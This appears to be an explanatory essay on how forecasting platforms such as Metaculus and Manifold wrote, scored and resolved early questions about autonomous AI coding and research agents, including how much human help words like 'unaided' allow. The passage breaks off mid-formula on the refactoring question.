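# How forecasting platforms worded and resolved their early questions about autonomous AI agents

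## How a forecasting question is written and resolved

A forecasting platform is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and later see how accurate they were. Metaculus collects probabilities directly and combines them into a community prediction, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in an outcome with a play currency called mana, and the market price represents the probability. Before 2024, users of these and a few similar sites were already asking when AI systems would write large programs, do research or earn money by themselves. Some of those questions now have an answer. Others ended without one or are still open, partly because of their wording.

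### The parts of a question

A question's headline is rarely enough to determine how it should resolve. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger. Those events may come months apart, so the question writer has to pick one.

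The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide how a question resolves. The fine print is the part of the criteria below the title that contains the definitions, exceptions and sources. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to put tedious details in the fine print and to make sure the title doesn't give a mistaken impression of how the question might resolve. These two pieces of advice conflict slightly, because moving details into the fine print leaves less information in the title, which is usually the part outsiders cite when they cite a forecast.

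Many questions also have a background section. Metaculus does not use it to decide the outcome, except in rare cases and on some older questions where the criteria make no sense without it. The exception for older questions is relevant to questions about AI from the site's early years.

A question opens for forecasts on one day and closes on another, after which nobody can change a forecast. The listed resolution date is often only a guess at when the answer will be known, and Metaculus does not treat it as binding. A binding deadline therefore has to be written into the question's text ("before January 1, 2040").

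The next part of a question is the source, such as a statistical office or a newspaper report. Reviewers using Metaculus' *Question checklist* must consider whether the author wants to forecast what a particular source will publish or what is true, because a source can disappear or change its method. If that happens, Metaculus looks for an equivalent unless the question's text forbids it. The last part is the resolver, the person or body that declares the outcome.

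### Binary questions, date questions and their endings

A binary question resolves YES or NO. For example, Metaculus users forecast whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. It fell below 5%, so the question resolved NO.

In a date question, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates on which an event might first occur. If the event happens within the range, the question resolves to the date it happened. If the range ends first, the question can resolve as later than the upper bound. A Metaculus question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved this way after its range ended on March 29, 2022. A date question cannot resolve NO, and one whose range extends decades ahead can stay open that long.

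Metaculus closes some questions without an outcome, labelling them "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. "Annulled" means that the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them or relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Metaculus introduced "Annulled" in April 2023 and previously used "Ambiguous" for both problems, so readers cannot tell from that label alone which problem an older question had.

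Resolving a Manifold market as N/A cancels it. Traders get their mana back, and Manifold also takes back any profit they made by selling early. A creator who thinks the answer lies between YES and NO can instead resolve the market to a percentage, which Metaculus doesn't allow for binary questions. One participant in the Manifold discussion *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommended this for events that only partly happened, suggesting a resolution such as 75% YES to end the argument.

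Closing a question stops forecasting on it, but the question remains unresolved until its resolver acts. On Manifold, the creator can reopen a closed market and extend it. Both platforms sometimes correct a resolution they find to be mistaken.

### Who decides

Any registered user can propose a question on Metaculus. Community-elected volunteer moderators review the proposals and send back those that are too loose. Only administrators can resolve a public question, and authors cannot reserve that power for themselves. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus hands the decision to a resolution council of one or more people named in advance. It rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, with exceptions for important ones.

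Manifold's founders took nearly the opposite approach, letting anyone create a market and then judge its outcome. The co-founder who signed the launch announcement as James complained that platforms with strict criteria end up asking only what is easy to check. Manifold allowed questions such as "Will I enjoy moving to Miami". He thought having one person decide would be simpler even for more objective questions, but he admitted that a creator might be dishonest, or that traders might disagree with the verdict and have no recourse.

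Manifold still leaves resolution to the creator's judgement, but moderators can now overturn it in exceptional cases. They may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the resolution is defensible, "even if poorly", Manifold tells them to comment and leave it alone. If the creator has vanished and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree unanimously on a reading, or they cancel the market. In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold also expects creators to clarify vague criteria while the market is running, so the text may change after traders have started betting.

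When a Manifold market resolves YES, one person has judged that the question's criteria were met. That person usually wrote the question and may have held shares in the market, so the resolution is weaker evidence of what happened than a decision by someone with no stake. But the creator knows what the question was supposed to mean, and a Metaculus administrator who is resolving an old question by someone who has left the site may not.

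### The Brier score

Once a question has an outcome, the platform can score the forecasts. The best-known measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from the public forecasting site of the company Good Judgment, has a worked example. Someone gives an event a 70% chance, and so gives 30% to its not happening. The event happens. The score is

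(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Had the event not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who shrugs and answers 50% gets 0.50 either way. (Many authors count only one of the two squares, which halves every number.)

A forecaster gets the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is p but reports q, her expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. For example, if she believes the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.42 when she reports 70% and 0.50 when she exaggerates to 90%.

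Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This formula has the same property, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. In the example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 99% scores −0.01 if right and −4.6 if wrong.

Both formulas take the outcome as given. If a question's wording supports two readings, the forecaster who said 70% scores 0.18 or 0.98 depending on which one the resolver chooses, regardless of how well she knows the subject.

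### The letter and the intent

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) retells the case of a contract on a North Korean missile test, offered by the betting site Tradesports. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched a missile, but the department declined to confirm the details that the contract required, so Tradesports settled the contract as if there had been no launch. The wording was clear but did not match what people wanted to know. Gil calls this defect misalignment and distinguishes it from ambiguity, where the text leaves it unclear what would count.

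In *Systematizing Epistemics*, the researcher David Manheim used an analogy from accounting to discuss whether a resolver should follow a question's text or its purpose. American accounting standards rely on detailed rules, while international ones rely more on general principles, such as good faith and an accurate picture of the company, and leave more to the accountant's judgement. Rules are predictable and require less trust in whoever applies them, but they go out of date and have to be updated. Manheim thought forecasting platforms had put most of their effort into rules and left the principles unstated.

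He also saw that forecasters want wording they can rely on, while readers want an answer to the question behind it. A question meant to predict COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could turn into a forecast of how fast laboratories would deploy tests, which is of little use to someone planning hospital beds.

Manheim's principles include well-specified criteria, a statement of intent where it would help, and a preference for the event itself over what a source reports about it. When asked in the comments what should happen if text and intent conflict, he gave intent a narrower role than his post might suggest. He said it should decide between readings of ambiguous wording but should not change the result when the wording is clear.

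A commenter replied that wording clear to one reader is unclear to another, citing a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to him and to its author but not to a fellow forecaster. The objection is a good one, because Manheim's rule works only after somebody has decided whether the text is clear, and in a hard case that is what people dispute. Manheim had conceded a similar point in the post, observing that ambiguity works badly in large, mixed groups, whose members do not know or trust one another. The users of a public forecasting site are such a group.

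However, strict wording can make a question miss the outcome it was meant to forecast. Manheim's example was a question on whether the Senate would pass a specific gun bill, identified by number. If Congress passed the same provisions as part of another bill, the question would resolve NO even though the policy had become law. He preferred to ask about "a bill such as" that one, but admitted that this would be harder to resolve under Metaculus' system.

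Metaculus mostly resolves questions by their written text. It compares the criteria to a legal contract because forecasters agreed to be judged by those words, and it often annuls a question when two careful readers could reasonably disagree about the outcome. GJ Open deliberately words some questions loosely, especially military ones, because a narrow definition could miss important ways an event might unfold. Gil points out that forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's judgment as well as the event. He still thinks a loose question with a trusted arbiter can be the better choice when nobody can find wording that is precise and also captures the intended event.

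These problems get worse the longer a question runs. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. Five years later it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. An arbiter settled the bet but, according to Gil, was not certain afterwards that the decision was right.

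### AI agents as a subject for questions

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal and carries out many steps towards it. In 2016 researchers used the word "agent" mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The typical agent then played a board game or a video game. By the spring of 2023 many people also used the word for a language model running in a loop. Ordinary software around the model fed its output back to it, gave it tools such as a browser or a code editor, and let it try again after a failure. Developers call that software scaffolding. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, made the idea widely known.

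A game such as chess is easy to judge because the rules define checkmate and anyone with the list of moves can verify the result. An election takes more work, but it has a fixed date and an authority that must publish a count. A task such as writing a large program has no such date or authority, and two competent engineers can disagree about whether the program is finished, how many failed attempts are acceptable, or whether the person who typed the instructions did part of the job.

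Metaculus recommends asking whether a clairvoyant who can see the future could say definitively that a question's criteria had or had not been met, a test it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. One of its examples of a question that is hard to settle with this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The clairvoyant would see everything the system did and still not know the answer. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, similarly gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example of an ambiguous term because it has many meanings.

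No administrator can test a large program in fifteen minutes, so question writers will normally have to rely on somebody else's published report, and nobody is obliged to run a test or publish a failure. Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve NO. It also warns about questions with no clear way to resolve NO, which can realistically only resolve YES or be annulled. A question about what an AI agent can do may have either fault, and if it has a firm deadline, it may resolve NO only because nobody ran the test.

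## The questions asked before 2024 and how they ended

Most of the questions in the table below are about writing code. Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) is the oldest with a known opening date. Later ones tended to name an amount or a score. Metaculus user LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs…* (2023) required 50,000 lines, while Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level…* (2021) used short programming-contest puzzles. Anthony's *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?* was about turning written rules into code, probably the rules of card games, since the question is tagged Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering. Another Metaculus question required 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code…* relaxed that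 standard.

Some Manifold users named a product or a job instead of an amount of code. Examples are Manifold's *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt…*, Manifold's *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI…* and Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*

Fewer questions concerned research. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects questions on one theme, includes "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?" Metaculus' *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023) covered a period of eight weeks. "Agentized" large language models are systems like Auto-GPT. Two Manifold questions concerned business: *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading…* and *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln…* A similar question, Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go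 make $1 million…* (2024), opened in April 2024, too late for the table.

The thirteen questions all ask whether a system will do coding, research or business work, and all have an archived page with a forecast, an outcome or a deadline. The list excludes questions about general intelligence and is far from complete. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) counted 259 questions about AI on Metaculus alone, and anyone can add a market to Manifold. A success rate calculated from these thirteen would therefore mean very little.

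A dash marks an item missing from the archived copy. A question without an opening date may have opened after 2023. "Open" and "waiting" give a question's status on the date of its last forecast, and some of these questions may have resolved since. The archived copies of three Manifold markets whose deadlines have passed show no ending, so the table gives their deadlines instead.

| Platform | Opened | Question | Last forecast found | Outcome or last recorded state |
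|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Dec. 31, 2016 | When will programs write programs for us? | Nov. 16, 2026 (at closing, Jan. 1, 2020) | Resolved to July 7, 2021 |
| Metaculus | June 18, 2021 | When will an AI … solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try? | May 12, 2027 (Sept. 2025) | Open |
| Manifold | By March 19, 2023 | Will an AI … create a website via text prompt by end of 2024? | 14% (undated) | Deadline end of 2024 |
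| Metaculus | May 3, 2023 | Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself? | 1% (at closing, June 30, 2023) | NO, July 5, 2023 |
| Metaculus | June 13, 2023 | When will a free and public AI … write working programs of 50k or more lines of code? | July 28, 2026 (at annulment) | Annulled June 25, 2024 |
| Metaculus | — | Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030? | 63% (Oct. 2024) | Closed, waiting |
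| Metaculus | — | Will an AI … reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines before 2030? | 90% (Oct. 2024) | Open |
| Metaculus | — | When will AIs program programs that can program AIs? | April 24, 2028 (2025) | Open |
| Manifold | — | In 2029, will any AI … construct "reasonably" bug-free code of >= 10k LOC …? | 80% (July 2025) | Open |
| Manifold | — | Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026? | — | NO, Jan. 6, 2026 |
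| Manifold | — | Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI … (by end of 2024) | — | NO |
| Manifold | — | Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 … starting with no more than $100 by 2026? | 11% (Dec. 15, 2025) | Deadline Jan. 1, 2026 |
| Manifold | — | Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln …? | — | Deadline August 2026 |

Five of the thirteen questions have a recorded ending. Three resolved NO, one resolved to a date, and Metaculus annulled the other.

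### "When will programs write programs for us?"

Between December 31, 2016, and January 1, 2020, 170 people made forecasts on this question, number 405 on Metaculus. When it closed, their median forecast was November 16, 2026. They gave a 25% chance to dates before March 27, 2023, and a 25% chance to dates after July 2032. Metaculus resolved the question to July 7, 2021, more than twenty months before the lower quartile and over five years before the median.

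The crowd did slightly better than that comparison suggests. Metaculus gives a "baseline" score of zero to a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range. The crowd scored 9.3, having put a little more weight on the early 2020s than an even spread would. It also could not react to anything in the last eighteen months before the resolution date, including the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, because the question had already closed.

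Archived copies of the question contain no fine print and don't explain the date. OpenAI researchers published their paper on Codex, a language model trained to write code, on July 7, 2021, which may explain it. Even if so, the criteria that Codex met are missing, and the question's title is vague. A compiler is a program that writes programs, and programmers had been using compilers for about sixty years when the question opened. The question's author presumably wanted more than a compiler, but could have meant a tool that completes a line, writes a short function from a description, or delivers a finished application.

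Whether question 405 shows that forecasters underestimated AI coding depends on whether the crowd was forecasting short functions or whole applications. If the bar was a short function, the crowd expected AI to reach it too late, and its record on whole applications is still unknown. The resolution does show that whoever resolved the question thought something available by July 2021 met the text.

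### The 50,000-line question

LordNPython's question opened on June 13, 2023, and could have run until 2050. Thirty-eight people forecast on it, and their combined estimate was July 28, 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on June 25, 2024.

The question's headline leaves several things open. For example, a company might offer its model for free but cap daily use below what a 50,000-line program requires, and a system could reach any line count by padding its code. The archived page gives the date of the annulment but no reason, so it is unclear whether either problem led to it. The date the crowd had predicted passed in July 2026. By then the question had been annulled, so nobody had to decide whether any AI system had met the standard.

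Annulment cancels the scores of all 38 forecasters, including anyone who was right about the technology. It also changes what a careful forecaster should report while a question is still open. Suppose she thinks a binary question has a 30% chance of resolving YES, a 50% chance of resolving NO and a 20% chance of annulment. Her forecast will count only in the first two cases, so her best report is the share of YES among them:

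0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375.

She should say 37.5%, although she thinks the chance of a YES is only 30%. A reader who takes her number as the chance that the event will happen and be recognized will overestimate that chance.

Platforms probably don't annul questions at random, so annulments can skew a track record as well as shrink it. A question is easy to resolve NO when the program crashes on its first line, or YES when a company sells it to thousands of customers. The hard cases are systems that nearly do the task, or do it with some help, and these are also the cases where forecasts are most likely to depend on the wording. Leaving them out would make the subject look more clear-cut than it is.

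### Open Philanthropy's tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for forecasters. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

That leaves 42 questions, or 38%. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and some were not yet due, so the 42 can't all be called badly written. Prieto doesn't give separate numbers for the questions that were not due and those that ended ambiguously, so the share of ambiguous questions could be anywhere from zero to somewhat under 38%.

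These questions were also much easier to resolve than the ones in the table. They fell into four groups: economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, counts of new research papers, measures of computing power, and the best published results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The resolver could look up a number for each question and didn't have to judge whether a large program worked or whether a system had acted alone. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how often questions that require such judgments resolve without problems.

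Prieto found no evidence that the crowd was too optimistic or too pessimistic about progress when he pooled all the resolved questions. When he separated them into groups, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. A question about an AI agent might resemble either kind, depending on whether it concerns a test score or practical use, so the pooled result could mislead someone trying to correct such a forecast.

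The crowd's average logarithmic score when questions closed was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions on Metaculus with a numerical or date answer. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread over the possible range. A Metaculus employee who commented on the forum version of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) thought the first comparison was somewhat unfair, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. He also pointed out that 70% is not as poor a result as it seems. Even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread over the eleven possible sums only two times in three, because an unlikely sum comes up the rest of the time.

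His point about closing dates also applies to question 405, which closed eighteen months before its resolution date. A score taken at closing partly measures how early the platform stopped accepting forecasts.

### Early resolutions and overdue questions

Date questions also create a problem for track records. If perfectly calibrated forecasters gave 100 of these questions a lower quartile at the end of 2025 and a median at the end of 2030, about 25 would have resolved by the end of 2025, all at or before the lower quartile, and the other 75 would still be open. Anyone who checked only the resolved questions would conclude that the crowd had expected much slower progress than occurred, even though its forecasts were well calibrated.

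Dillon faced this problem in his 2021 analysis. Of the 41 date questions about AI on Metaculus, seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved earlier than the crowd's median, five of them before its lower quartile. He saw that these figures were nearly useless by themselves, so he used forecasts made a quarter of the way through each question's life to check how many of the unresolved questions should have resolved by the time of his analysis.

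| Crowd's chance that the question would have resolved by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Taking the lowest probability in each of the top three bands, the crowd expected at least 5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.25 = 5.75 of those eleven questions to have resolved, but only four had. This suggested that the crowd expected events slightly too early, although it had seemed to expect them too late on the resolved questions. Dillon was reluctant to make much of such a small sample, also because users' comments indicated that one of the overdue questions perhaps should have resolved already, which would raise the count to five.

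A question about when an event will happen can remain open because the event hasn't happened, or because it has and nobody has resolved the question. Someone who had written many unresolved AI questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks. Eighteen months later, Dillon added a note saying that this had not happened.

Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have…* (2023) asked when such a system would first be reported to have caused significant real-world harm. It opened on May 14, 2023, and closed to forecasts less than four weeks later, with a median of May 5, 2024, and an upper quartile of January 13, 2025. It was still unresolved in February 2025, perhaps because no such report had appeared or because people disagreed about what counts as significant. The delay could also be routine, since the scheduled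 resolution date is January 1, 2027.

Forecasts on open date questions also tend to move later as time passes. In July 2025 the median for the contest-coding question was April 5, 2027. By September it was May 12, 2027, according to the list of related questions on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). The median can move later even if forecasters haven't become more pessimistic. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, its median date stays the same distance in the future, so it moves one day later each day the event doesn't happen.

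The lower quartile of that forecast was July 21, 2025, in the July copy and September 10, 2025, in the September copy. In both months, then, the crowd gave about a 25% chance that the event had already happened or was about to happen. Some forecasters may have believed that a system had met the standard but that Metaculus hadn't resolved the question yet.

Dillon didn't expect the same selection effect in binary questions. He was right about questions whose deadlines have passed, but a question with a 2030 deadline can resolve YES in 2026 and usually cannot resolve NO until 2030. Until then, the resolved questions with that deadline will be mostly those that resolved YES. The distortion in his data was probably small, because all the resolved binary questions had run for less than a year, with a median of 77 days.

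Forty-one of those binary questions asked whether some development would occur by a deadline. The crowd expected about 17 to resolve YES, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer YES resolutions only 2.5% of the time. Dillon treated this as only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, because one slow year in AI can affect many questions at once.

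Questions with short deadlines can also make a crowd look more skilled than it is. The 226 forecasters on the question of whether an agentized LLM would improve itself settled on 1%, and their baseline score was 81.3 when it resolved NO. Metaculus uses somewhat different scales for binary and date questions, so that score is not directly comparable with the 9.3 for question 405. Still, it is usually easy to predict that something dramatic won't happen within eight weeks, and anyone compiling resolved questions will find many of this kind before the thirty-year questions resolve.

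### Forecasting the resolver

Some of the surprising NO resolutions in Dillon's sample had little to do with what AI systems could do. In some cases, performance on a task hadn't improved, apparently because nobody had tried. In another, a system had met the technical specification, but its developers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. Forecasters therefore also had to predict whether anyone would attempt a task and whether developers would submit their results.

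Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that some system will have the capability in question by the deadline. If one does, she gives a YES resolution only 60%, because somebody has to test the system, publish the result and satisfy the resolver. If no system has the capability, she still gives YES 10%, since a company may exaggerate or a resolver may read the criteria generously. Her forecast should be

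0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45.

She should report 45% even though she thinks the capability will probably exist. Reporting 70%, the probability she gives to the capability existing, would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.495 to 0.62.

A reader who wants to recover her opinion about the technology has to work backward. If *q* is her forecast, *a* the chance of YES when the capability exists and *b* the chance of YES when it doesn't, then the probability of the capability is

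(*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.70.

But the platform publishes only *q*. If a second forecaster expects a more lenient resolver, with *a* at 90% and *b* still at 10%, her forecast of 45% implies about a 44% chance of the capability. The two forecasters post the same number even though they disagree considerably about AI. For the same reason, the 90% on Metaculus and the 80% on Manifold for 10,000 lines of code don't necessarily show that Metaculus users were more confident in the technology. The questions have different wordings and resolvers, and the forecasts date from different months.

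Some uncertainty about whether the capability exists remains after the question resolves. With the first forecaster's numbers, a YES would raise her probability that it exists from 70% to 0.42/0.45, or about 93%. A NO would lower it only to 0.28/0.55, or about 51%. She would still think it slightly more likely than not that a system could do the task but that nobody had shown it to the resolver's satisfaction.

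These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real questions about agents. Still, a YES is stronger evidence than a NO whenever a capability can easily go unrecognized and false claims are seldom accepted, which is probably true of most questions that require published proof. The three NOs in the table are therefore weaker evidence about what AI systems could do than three YESes would have been, though how much weaker depends on how each creator applied the criteria.

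### Grading the 2016 expert survey

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when AI would manage a range of tasks, including 32 narrow ones such as folding laundry and writing a high school essay. The survey had no resolver to declare later whether AI had done them, so anyone who wants to score the 352 respondents' forecasts has to decide the outcomes first.

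In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that AI had reached eleven of the 32 milestones, though he called the exercise hard and subjective. By his count, the experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late, so they showed no consistent bias. One of the eleven was writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. He judged that AI had reached this milestone in 2021, five years before the experts' median forecast of 2026.

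Two other people who looked at the survey in early 2023 at first disagreed about the same milestone, which they called "write good Python code". According to the survey, the system would be given only a description of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Codex had been trained on public code that included many finished versions of quicksort. One grader thought this disqualified it, because it had received much more than the survey allowed. The other thought "given" referred to what the system receives when asked to do the task, and said that a restriction on training would have used the word "trained". He compared it with the survey's StarCraft milestone, where a system plays "given" a video of the screen, which nobody would take to mean that the system may never have learned from anything else.

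His reading seems the more natural one, and he counted the milestone as met. The objection still has some merit, because the survey question may well have been meant to test whether a machine could work out an algorithm from examples, and a model that has seen quicksort thousands of times doesn't show that. In 2016 few people would have expected a system to learn programming by reading most of the public code on the internet, so there was little reason to rule it out.

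Such verdicts can noticeably change a score. The same grader later reversed two others after a reader challenged him, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in a game. This raised the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21 on the one-square scale, where answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Changing two of the 32 verdicts therefore removed a third of the experts' advantage over answering 50% every time.

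The survey's definition of success also makes its forecasts hard to score. The questionnaire, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. The experts were 90% sure that AI would be able to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by the time Alexander wrote. He counted this as their one serious miss because no AI had done it, but the reason may only be that no major laboratory was interested in the game.

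AI Impacts repeated the questions with the same wording in the summer of 2022. The new respondents put the Python milestone in 2025, four years after Alexander says AI had reached it. He wondered whether they had assumed that any task on the list must still be unsolved. To check, he looked at five milestones that judges said ChatGPT met about three months after the survey. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years, so he concluded that they really were bad at predicting AI progress.

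The experts may also have used stricter standards than the judges. An expert who agreed that Codex had an unfair advantage on quicksort would have said in 2022 that the Python milestone had not yet been met, and might have judged ChatGPT just as strictly. This explanation works less well for poker, where all three judges agreed that the program Pluribus had met the milestone in 2019, yet the median answer in 2022 was 2027.

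## "Unaided" and "autonomously": how much human help is allowed

The two graders who disagreed about quicksort were arguing over what training data a system may receive and still get credit for a task. Questions about AI agents raise the same problem with human help, because someone has to tell an agent what to do and usually checks what it has done.

Question writers often addressed human help in a word or two. One Manifold question in the table asked whether an AI would "autonomously" earn money, and the contest-coding question required success on the "first try". Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line…* asked for a result "in one go". The AI Impacts expert surveys used "unaided".

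"Unaided" limits who does the work, and "autonomously" limits who makes the decisions. An agent can be autonomous without being unaided, for example if it decides by itself to hire a freelancer. A program that translates a document sentence by sentence works unaided but decides hardly anything. "In one go" limits only the number of attempts, so a person could still spend weeks preparing a single attempt.

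### Where "unaided" came from

Before AI Impacts ran its surveys, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". In their questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they defined it as one that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and they didn't mention human help.

The 2016 AI Impacts survey used a more demanding definition. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts (2022) repeated the sentence in its next questionnaire. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service. The definition doesn't specify what counts as aid.

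"Unaided" presumably excludes a machine that beats a radiologist only when another radiologist checks the doubtful scans. It probably doesn't require the machine to work out which scans to read, because the human workers in the comparison get their instructions from someone too. The word "cheaply" already rules out some help. If a machine replaces a worker earning $40 an hour but needs a supervisor earning $50 an hour to watch it all day, it isn't cheaper. "Unaided" also excludes help that costs almost nothing.

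GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey of the American public that left out the word "unaided". The survey question was about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and GovAI called the 2016 definition stricter. The definitions also differ in how many tasks they cover and whom the machine has to beat, so comparing the forecasts can't show how much difference "unaided" made.

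AI Impacts kept the word "unaided" in its definition of high-level machine intelligence for the 2023 survey. The combined forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The definition hadn't changed, so it can't explain the shift, although some researchers may have pictured a different amount of help after a year of using ChatGPT. Nobody had to decide how much help "unaided" allowed for the survey, but whoever resolves a forecasting question that uses such a word eventually has to decide what it means.

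### The kinds of help

Suppose a restaurant owner wants an AI agent to build a website for taking reservations. She has to set the goal, even if she only types "build me a booking site". She might also specify every page and cancellation rule in detail. Someone has to build the scaffolding that lets the model run its code and read the error messages. The agent may need permission to use her server, or an answer to a question she hadn't considered, such as whether guests can book for the same evening. She can run the agent five times and choose the best site. She can also review the site, notice that it double-books tables, and either fix the code herself or tell the agent to fix it.

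A question can be clear about one of these kinds of help and vague about the rest. Manifold's question about entry-level coders allows extra infrastructure and discussions with managers. In Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, the site's co-founder James Grugett planned to write roughly a paragraph of instructions and leave a few comments on the result. The later *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) let a system use any tool "as long as it doesn't receive human input".

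The table shows what each of them allows. A dash means that the description doesn't settle the point.

| Kind of help | Refactoring question | Entry-level coder question | Small-feature question | Carlini's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably |
| Detailed specification | Optional preferences only | Yes | About a paragraph | — |
| Scaffolding | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
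| Permissions | Yes, if the system asks | — | — | No |
| Answers midway | Only about permissions and installation | Yes | — | No |
| Choosing among attempts | No | — | — | — |
| Review and correction | No | Yes, through managers' feedback | A few comments | No feedback to the system |

Carlini's rule seems to be the strictest. Taken literally, it would exclude even the prompt that starts the task, which he can't have meant. But it doesn't clearly exclude having a person run the system many times and keep the best result, since choosing among finished results gives the system no input.

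That omission could matter a great deal. If a system succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Someone who sees only the chosen result might think the system nearly always succeeds. The person choosing has helped by identifying which attempt worked, and this can be difficult for a large program.

### The refactoring question

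Manifold user Guillaume asked whether an AI would be able to refactor a codebase of more than 10,000 lines before 2026, which means reorganizing the code without changing what it does. The new code had to be readable and consistent, keep all existing features, and be more efficient where possible.

He expected the system to work out everything it needed from the code and configuration files. Users could state preferences beforehand about architecture, naming and the like, but the system had to be able to work without them. During the work, a person could help only when the system asked for something like administrator rights to install a package. The system could test and revise its work any number of times before delivering a single final version, but a user could not keep rerunning the same request until it succeeded.

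These rules probably owe a lot to one trader on Manifold, who asked Guillaume four questions:

- How would anyone test this, and would a single successful example be enough?
- Could a person change the code afterwards, and if so, how many lines?
- Did "one go" mean a single attempt without feedback or re-runs?
- Did it still count as one attempt if the system kept revising its code until it compiled?

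Guillaume replied that a single lucky success wouldn't be enough and that nobody could edit the output. He allowed internal revisions but not re-runs. Parts of his replies appear almost word for word in the description, so he seems to have added them to the criteria after trading began. Without them, "in one go" could have excluded agents that fix their own errors, as coding agents normally do.

Internal retries and re-runs by a user both give the system more chances, but they differ in who recognizes a failure. Suppose a single attempt is good with probability *p*, and the system's own tests accept a bad attempt with probability *f*. If the tests never reject a good attempt and the system continues until something passes, the chance that the final version is good is

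*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

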